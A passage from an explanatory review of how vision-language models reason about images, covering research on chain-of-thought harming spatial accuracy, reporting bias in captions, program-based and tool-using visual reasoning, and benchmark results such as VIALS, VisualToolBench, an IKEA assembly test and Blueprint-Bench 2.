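Kancheti and colleagues found a similar pattern on 13 spatial benchmarks, where asking models to reason step by step lowered accuracy by about 3 points on average. Seven of eight models trained with reinforcement learning scored below the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although two were within 0.2 points of it. The researchers then replaced every picture with a grey rectangle and added the option "Cannot determine from the image". Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose that option 76.4% of the time when answering directly but only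 43.4% of the time after reasoning, so written reasoning can evidently make mirages more common. Asking for reasoning affected OpenAI's GPT-5 models much less on the ordinary questions, changing their scores by at most 1.2 points.

The natural explanation is that a model relies less and less on the picture as it writes. *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) reports that attention also moves to irrelevant parts of the picture during reasoning. But *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that reinforcement learning increased attention from the reasoning to the picture in the later layers of three families of open models. This finding and that of Liu and colleagues can both be correct, because Li, Li and Zhou compared each model with its supervised fine-tuned version from before reinforcement learning, whereas Liu and colleagues compared reasoning models with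 the original models.

*Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) tested the forgetting explanation directly, using two-choice questions about position and depth and reasoning chains of up to 512 tokens. In the main comparison, reasoning lowered accuracy for seven of eight small open models, by 1.4 to 9.2 points. Much of the loss came from one set of drawings in which the nearer shape was always larger. Without that set, three models did significantly worse with reasoning and one did better.

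Meaningless text of the same length changed accuracy by at most 2.3 points when Zhang placed it in a separate turn, which suggests that length is not the cause of the damage. Showing the picture again after the reasoning recovered at most 0.8 points, which suggests that the models had not simply forgotten it. Forgetting may not explain the errors in Liu and colleagues' perception tests either, because the reasoning chains there averaged only between 90 and 190 tokens.

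Zhang's explanation is that the models rely on what they have already written. In one test, Zhang kept a model's written reasoning, removed its conclusion, and replaced the photograph with its mirror image, which reverses left and right. Zhang then measured the picture's effect on the answer, from 0 points if the answer ignored the picture to 100 if it always followed it. For seven open models, the average effect was 69.6 points when they answered directly but only 3.4 points with the old reasoning in place. Once a model has written "the cup is on the left", the picture therefore has little further effect on its answer.

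Reasoning therefore helps mainly when the written statement is more accurate than a direct answer would have been. Zhang examined 3,014 cases in which seven models were right when answering directly but wrong after reasoning. In 57% of them, the last relation the model wrote was false. In another 24%, the relation was true but the model drew the wrong answer from it, for example when the question reversed the order of the two objects.

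Newer models do better. Step-by-step reasoning didn't hurt any of the six frontier models Zhang tested. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon followed the picture when it was changed to contradict what they had written. Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4 followed their text, but Zhang had switched off their reasoning, which may explain the difference. GPT-6 Astra also scored higher on Humanity's Sixth Sense at higher reasoning effort, which suggests that more thinking can help a model that keeps checking the picture.

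Small models may be able to learn this habit. Zhang fine-tuned one open model on examples where the written reasoning stayed the same and only the picture determined the right answer. The model then followed photographs again when they contradicted its text. Forgetting the image may still matter in reasoning chains much longer than 512 tokens. *Remember-R1* (2026) addresses that problem with rewards for mentioning key visual details, keeping attention on the picture in later steps, and focusing on the relevant regions. These rewards slowed the decline in attention to the picture.

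### True but irrelevant details

A model can also read a picture correctly and then reason from the wrong part of it. Sun, Zhan and colleagues tested this in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (June 2026) with 506 questions, mostly about mathematics, charts and academic subjects. An image generator added something true but irrelevant to each picture, and people checked that the right answer hadn't changed.

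| Model | Original picture | With distraction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0% | 73.7% |
| MMR1 (reasoning version of the above) | 83.4% | 75.3% |
| OpenVLThinker (reasoning version of the above) | 82.2% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 84.8% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 85.0% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% |

With the distractions, all six reasoning versions of the Qwen models lost more accuracy than the models they came from. Noise, blur and similar damage to the same pictures produced no such consistent difference, so a general weakness with altered images doesn't explain the larger losses. MMR1 lost more accuracy than the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B but still scored higher with the distractions. The newer Qwen3 reasoning model lost less than the older Qwen2.5 model, which had no reasoning training.

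The models mentioned the added detail much more often in wrong answers than in correct ones. GPT-5 mentioned it in 53.4% of its wrong answers and 9.1% of its correct ones. This suggests that the detail often misled the model's reasoning, although a model that was already stuck might also mention more of what it saw. Sun and colleagues didn't test the frontier models of late 2026.

### What captions leave out

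Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that a model sometimes gives. If the model miscounts on every attempt, all the advantages are zero, so it has to learn some counting from other data first.

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that image captions teach such skills poorly because people leave out what seems obvious or unimportant, a tendency linguists call reporting bias. Somebody posting a photograph of a crowd writes "at the game today!" rather than "37 people standing behind a field".

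The researchers searched for words about position, number, negation and time in LAION-2B, a web collection with around two billion captions. They then checked samples by hand to see whether the words described something visible. They estimate that only 0.1% of captions describe a spatial relation, 1.7% a count, 0.1% a negation and 0.2% an order in time. By comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2% of captions.

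They also tested the four skills with multiple-choice questions, except that the text-generating models gave counts as numbers.

| Model | Position | Negation | Counting | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 11.1% | 50.0% |
| Largest CLIP model tested | 28.4% | 12.7% | 59.0% | 52.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.7% | 28.4% | 48.9% | 74.5% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6% | 41.3% | 83.8% | 80.5% |
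| Qwen2-VL-7B | 98.3% | 56.1% | 85.8% | 84.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6% | 64.7% | 88.2% | 97.0% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

CLIP scored below chance on negation because it tends to ignore the word "not". Each question had three wrong captions that negated something true of the object and one correct caption that negated something false, so a model that ignores "not" gives the wrong captions higher scores.

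Kamath and colleagues compared 32 CLIP models with different sizes and amounts of training to find out whether scale would solve the problem. More computation didn't improve results on position or time, and it helped only slightly with negation. It helped with counting, but reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computation. Adding captions translated from other languages to one model's training data lowered its accuracy on three of the four tests.

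This is good evidence about CLIP, but weaker for models that generate text. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on position rose from 37.6% to 61.7% when its size increased from 7 to 13 billion parameters, with the same training data. Qwen2-VL-7B and several closed models nearly solved the position test. Nobody outside the companies knows whether better data, more data or something else made the difference. All the models in the table are also several generations old.

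Kamath and colleagues then asked people to caption 100 photographs under four sets of instructions. Three sets came from existing datasets, and the researchers wrote the fourth to ask for all four kinds of information.

| Instructions | Position | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (no request for these details) | 8% | 23% | 2% | 2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (asks for counts and positions) | 17% | 38% | 3% | 0% |
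| PixMo (asks for counts and positions) | 21% | 43% | 12% | 1% |
| Kamath and colleagues (ask for all four) | 14% | 39% | 52% | 44% |

People mostly supplied the details that the instructions asked for. In a separate test, people who had to write longer captions added more of what they already tended to mention, but not the other kinds of information.

The researchers couldn't afford to train a large model on captions written this way, so they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on about 26,000 existing examples. Of these, 39% involved counting, the same share as in their captions. The model's counting accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary examples. The extra counting data therefore added 3.7 points, or about 19 of the 507 test pictures. Molmo 7B-D, whose developers had asked for counts from the start and also collected the positions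 of objects, scored 83.8%.

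## Programs, tools and repeated inspection of the image

Training on more counting examples can improve the next version of a model, but developers can also leave the weights unchanged and give part of the work to other software. For example, a detector can find the objects in a picture, and ordinary code can compare their positions.

In *Explain Before You Answer*, Ke, Hsu and colleagues (2025) survey more than 260 papers on answering visual questions in explicit steps. They contrast models that answer directly with methods that produce intermediate steps, each of which can refer to a particular part of the picture. They argue that such steps make errors easier to find, reduce reliance on language priors and help with new combinations. Whether the steps also make answers more accurate depends on how well each one works.

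### Programs that call separate components

In *Neural Module Networks* (2015), Andreas and colleagues built a different network for each question out of small, reusable modules. A parser used the question's wording to select the modules, such as one that finds an object and one that describes it, and to determine how to connect them. They trained the modules jointly on questions and answers.

Two later systems used language models to write the programs and existing vision models to carry out the steps, so they needed no new training. In VisProg (2022), by Gupta and Kembhavi, GPT-3 wrote a short program after seeing a few examples. ViperGPT (2023), by Surís, Menon and Vondrick, produced ordinary Python code. For the kitchen question, such a program could look like this:

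```
fridges   = find(image, "refrigerator")
white     = [f for f in fridges if colour(f) == "white"]
fridge    = white[0]
furniture = find(image, "furniture")
on_right  = [x for x in furniture if x.left > fridge.right]
nearest   = min(on_right, key=lambda x: x.left)
answer    = name(nearest)
```

The function "find" calls an object detector, which returns a box around each object. The functions "colour" and "name" call other vision models, and the rest is exact arithmetic. Suppose the refrigerator's box spans horizontal pixels 300 to 480, the chair's spans 520 to 640 and a table's spans 700 to 900. The chair and the table both start to the right of pixel 480, so the program keeps both, picks the nearer one and returns "chair".

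Anyone can check this by drawing the boxes on the photograph. The answer also has to follow from the boxes, whereas a model that writes a chain of thought can state a true relation and still give the wrong answer.

But one wrong detection can make the answer wrong. If the detector misses the refrigerator and labels a white cupboard between pixels 600 and 690 as one, every later line runs as intended and the program returns "table". The detector may have given the cupboard a confidence score of only 55%, but the program handles the label as if it were certain. If the detector finds no refrigerator, the third line fails and the program stops, so the error is easy to notice.

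The rule can also be wrong. If the chair stands partly in front of the refrigerator, its box might start at pixel 470. A person would still say the chair is on the right, but this program would discard it. In VisProg and ViperGPT, the language model wrote the program from the question without seeing the picture, so it couldn't adjust the rule to the scene. Fixed programs work better for problems with exact rules, such as the handwritten sums described earlier, than for questions that use everyday words like "beside".

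### A model that looks again

The model now receives the image itself, uses a harness to crop, enlarge or measure it, and chooses each step based on the previous result.

An early method for repeated inspection was V* (2023), a guided search by Wu and Xie. When a model couldn't find an object it needed, V* searched the image region by region, starting where such objects usually are. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could crop, enlarge and rotate images as part of its chain of thought. Current agents can also write their own programs to measure things in an image.

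Enlarging a picture can give the model more visual tokens for the same detail, even though it adds no information. Qwen3-VL uses one token for each block of 32 by 32 pixels, so a picture of 412 by 409 pixels yields about 160 tokens, and the same picture at four times the width and height yields about 2,600. Cropping can help even more if the software shrinks a large photograph before the model receives it, because the crop can come from the full-size original.

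### Early results with image tools

Scale Labs' *VisualToolBench (VTB)* measures how well models use tools to answer questions about images. It has 1,204 tasks with 2,893 images from medicine, finance, sports, science and general use. A model can make up to 20 tool calls per task, and the questions don't specify which tool to use. The tools include web search, a calculator and Python for editing the images. OpenAI's o4-mini checks each answer against a list of requirements, and the model passes the task only if its answer meets all the critical ones.

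GPT-5 in its thinking mode scored 18.44%, the highest of the 16 models in the original comparison. Scores are low partly because Scale Labs kept a task only if at least two of three leading models had failed it. On the current leaderboard, the same GPT-5 mode scores 18.7%, GPT-5.4 scores 29.2% and Muse Spark 1.1 scores 44.8%. The leaderboard includes no GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models, so the best models of late 2026 may score higher.

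The models did not always use their tools well. Even with tools, perception errors accounted for 70–82% of failures. GPT-5 scored higher than the older o3 while making fewer tool calls per task, about 8 compared with about 13. People writing reference solutions usually needed fewer than five.

Without tools, GPT-5's performance dropped by 11–14%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's improved by 2.7%. Scale Labs doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative changes, which makes a big difference for scores below 20%.

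### The same scientific images with and without tools

Lau, Udumulla and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about how much tools help. Their test, *VIALS*, has 161 questions about images that life scientists use at work, including microscope pictures, diagrams of DNA, and gels, in which proteins or pieces of DNA form separate bands or spots. They first gave each model the images and question in a single call, then let it crop, enlarge and measure the images with code. The table shows average accuracy over three runs, along with the increase in tokens for OpenCode, an open-source harness.

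| Model | Without tools | With OpenCode | With Codex or Claude Code | Tokens with OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.4% | 65.8% | 64.2% | 139 times as many |
| Kimi K3 | 20.9% | 64.2% | – | 28 times |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.5% | 60.7% | – | 432 times |
| Grok 4.6 | 20.5% | 45.8% | – | 37 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5% | 40.4% | 49.1% | 11 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.5% | 35.2% | – | 285 times |
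| GLM-4.6V | 10.8% | 7.0% | – | 10 times |

Six of the seven models improved by 14 to 43 points with OpenCode. Lau and colleagues conclude that the models already had much of the scientific knowledge they needed but couldn't apply it when they had to answer in a single call. This is reasonable, because OpenCode didn't change the models' weights. But as in the harness tests on Humanity's Sixth Sense, the models also wrote far more text, which may explain part of the gain.

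Token use alone can't explain why some models gained more than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro used about a million tokens per attempt and gained 13.7 points, while Kimi K3 used just over half as many and gained 43.3.

The results also show that it's hard to say how much of a score is due to the model and how much to the harness, because the effect of each depends on the other. Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with Claude Opus 5 lowers accuracy by 2.1 points without tools but raises it by 25.4 points with OpenCode.

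Models' scores without tools poorly predicted their scores with them. The top six models were within six points of each other without tools but about 31 points apart with OpenCode, where GPT-5.6 Sol fell from joint first to fifth.

At least for these two models, using a harness mattered more than which harness it was. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 8.7 points higher with Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than with OpenCode, but used about 3.5 times as many tokens. Claude Opus 5 scored about the same with Claude Code as with OpenCode.

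Lau and colleagues argue that a competent model shouldn't need these tools, because scientists can answer the questions fairly quickly just by viewing the images. The experts took 16 minutes per task on average, including time to write a justification. But measuring is the proper method for at least one task, where the right answer depends on one band being 5% stronger than another. The researchers confirmed that difference with densitometry, which measures how dark bands are. Four of the ten models tested without tools called the two bands equal.

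### Getting the same answer three times

Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) is a November rerun of the test with newer models and another open-source harness. It uses pass^3 scoring, so a task counts only if all three answers are correct.

Gemini 4 Carbon consistently solved 103 of the 161 tasks (64%), GPT-6 Astra 101 (63%), and Kimi K3.1 Pro 45%. Yet GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro each answered about three quarters of the tasks correctly at least once, so GPT-6 Astra was inconsistent on about 20 tasks and Kimi K3.1 Pro on nearly 50. It would be hard to tell from a single run which of Kimi's correct answers were lucky.

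In the original study, every model scored below 17% on this measure without tools. The rise to 64% came from both newer models and the use of tools, and comparing the two scores doesn't show how much each contributed.

Making more tool calls didn't reliably improve results. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 60% and 59%, but Claude made 3.6 times as many calls per task. Artificial Analysis also found that more capable models tended to call fewer tools. This pattern doesn't show that extra calls cause errors, because a model that struggles to read a picture has more reason to keep checking it.

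One example shows how repeated inspection can fail. The task was to estimate the molecular weight of a faint protein spot, labelled 22, on a gel. Heavier proteins appear higher on the gel, and a column of bands with known weights, called a ladder, provides the scale. The right answer was 40–50 kilodaltons (kDa).

GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image four times, looked at it and answered correctly in six turns, without measuring anything. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 18 turns. It measured the ladder and estimated the weight M at height y from the nearest bands above and below, with heights y₁ and y₂ and weights M₁ and M₂:

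log M = log M₁ + (y − y₁) / (y₂ − y₁) × (log M₂ − log M₁)

This gave 48.7 kDa for the centre of the spot, which is also correct. The same calculation gives 53.0 kDa at the height of the printed "22", just 13 pixels higher.

Grok 4.7 took 27 turns, viewed 20 images and drew grids and guide lines, but it wrongly answered 50–70 kDa. Its explanation referred to the label and the arrow, so it apparently measured from those instead of the spot. Claude Opus 5 similarly measured the wrong thing in the question about the falling light bulb.

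The steps were still useful to anyone checking the answer. Grok's final image had a circle around the printed number, so a scientist could see at once what had gone wrong, which the answer "50–70 kDa" alone would not have shown. But checking 27 turns may take longer than reading the gel.

Inspection cost $0.02 per task with GPT-6 Luna and $1.77 with Grok 4.7. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.06, about a thirtieth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which scored only two points higher. These differences are a good reason to choose a model carefully, but cost is a weak objection to tools in general, since even $1.77 is far less than most scientists earn in 16 minutes.

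### What a closer look can't supply

Some questions need information that enlarging the image can't provide. In one flow cytometry task from the original study, the model had to place a boundary between two groups of living cells on a plot. Without tools, Claude Opus 5 put the boundary between the living cells and the debris. A larger plot would make both boundaries easier to see but wouldn't show which one the scientist wanted. Choosing the right one required interpreting the question and identifying what each cluster represented.

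Lau and colleagues report that most of the failures that remained with tools were errors such as misreading the conventions of a scientific diagram or misapplying specialist knowledge. A search tool or a reference manual could help with some of these. Depth is harder to recover from a single photograph, and harnesses barely changed the number of depth errors on Humanity's Sixth Sense.

### Furniture and floor plans

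In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a test in which models compare photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture with the official instructions, find the step that went wrong and roughly describe the problem. According to IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, the models had a tool for enlarging images and a Python interpreter. Epoch's staff made deliberate mistakes while assembling three pieces of furniture, and took 60 photographs at different stages. Xataka's *Tenemos un nuevo "benchmark" para la IA* explains that the staff sometimes carried on after a mistake so that it wouldn't always be in the last visible step.

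GPT-6 Astra scored 80%, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 70% and Claude Opus 5 scored 61%. Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model of November 2025, scored 28%. The models had the same kinds of tools, so most of the improvement presumably came from the models, including their skill at using the tools. The test has no condition without tools, so it doesn't measure how much the tools contributed.

Some of the photographs show correct assembly, so the score also measures whether a model can recognize that nothing is wrong. Gemini and Qwen models nearly always reported a mistake, which could lead a user to take apart a correctly built shelf. Earlier OpenAI and Anthropic models often missed real errors.

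With only 60 photographs, a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about ten points either way if the photographs were independent. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because photographs of the same piece of furniture resemble each other. The rise from 28% to 80% is far too large to be chance, but GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 is only about six photographs. Epoch warns that the results may not apply to other physical tasks, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini*.

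GPT-6 Astra took a median of three minutes per photograph, and earlier leading models took two to ten times as long. Three minutes is acceptable for checking a finished wardrobe but slow for someone holding a panel in place while they wait for the answer.

Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* requires models to combine many views of the same place. A model draws an apartment's floor plan from about 20 interior photographs. It does this for 50 apartments in turn and can keep notes from one to the next.

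Half of the score depends on which rooms are connected. If A is the set of connections in the real apartment and B the set in the model's plan, this part is the Jaccard similarity:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose an apartment has six connections, and a model draws six, of which four are right. The two sets contain eight different connections and share four of them, so J is 0.5. The other half of the score covers the number of doors in each room, the total numbers of rooms and doors, how densely the rooms are connected, and orientation. Andon Labs then rescales the total so that random plans score 0 and perfect ones score 1.

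Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as people. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.512 and GPT-6 Astra 0.497. GPT-5.5, one of the three leading models when the test came out in May 2026, scored 0.362. The human score comes from only 12 of the 50 apartments, so people and Gemini 4 Carbon might not score equally on the same apartments.

The score also leaves out things that matter in a real floor plan. A mirror image of the correct plan earns full marks, because the scoring allows for rotation and reflection. None of the score's six parts measures room size, although the task includes drawing the rooms' relative sizes.

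The notes could also help in an unintended way, since the best models, according to Andon Labs, use them to record what apartments are typically like. That knowledge is useful when the photographs don't show what is behind a door, but it could also lead a model to draw a typical apartment instead of the one in the pictures. Running the test without the notepad would show how much of the score depends on it, and including a few apartments with unusual layouts would show whether models ever rely on their notes when the photographs contradict them.
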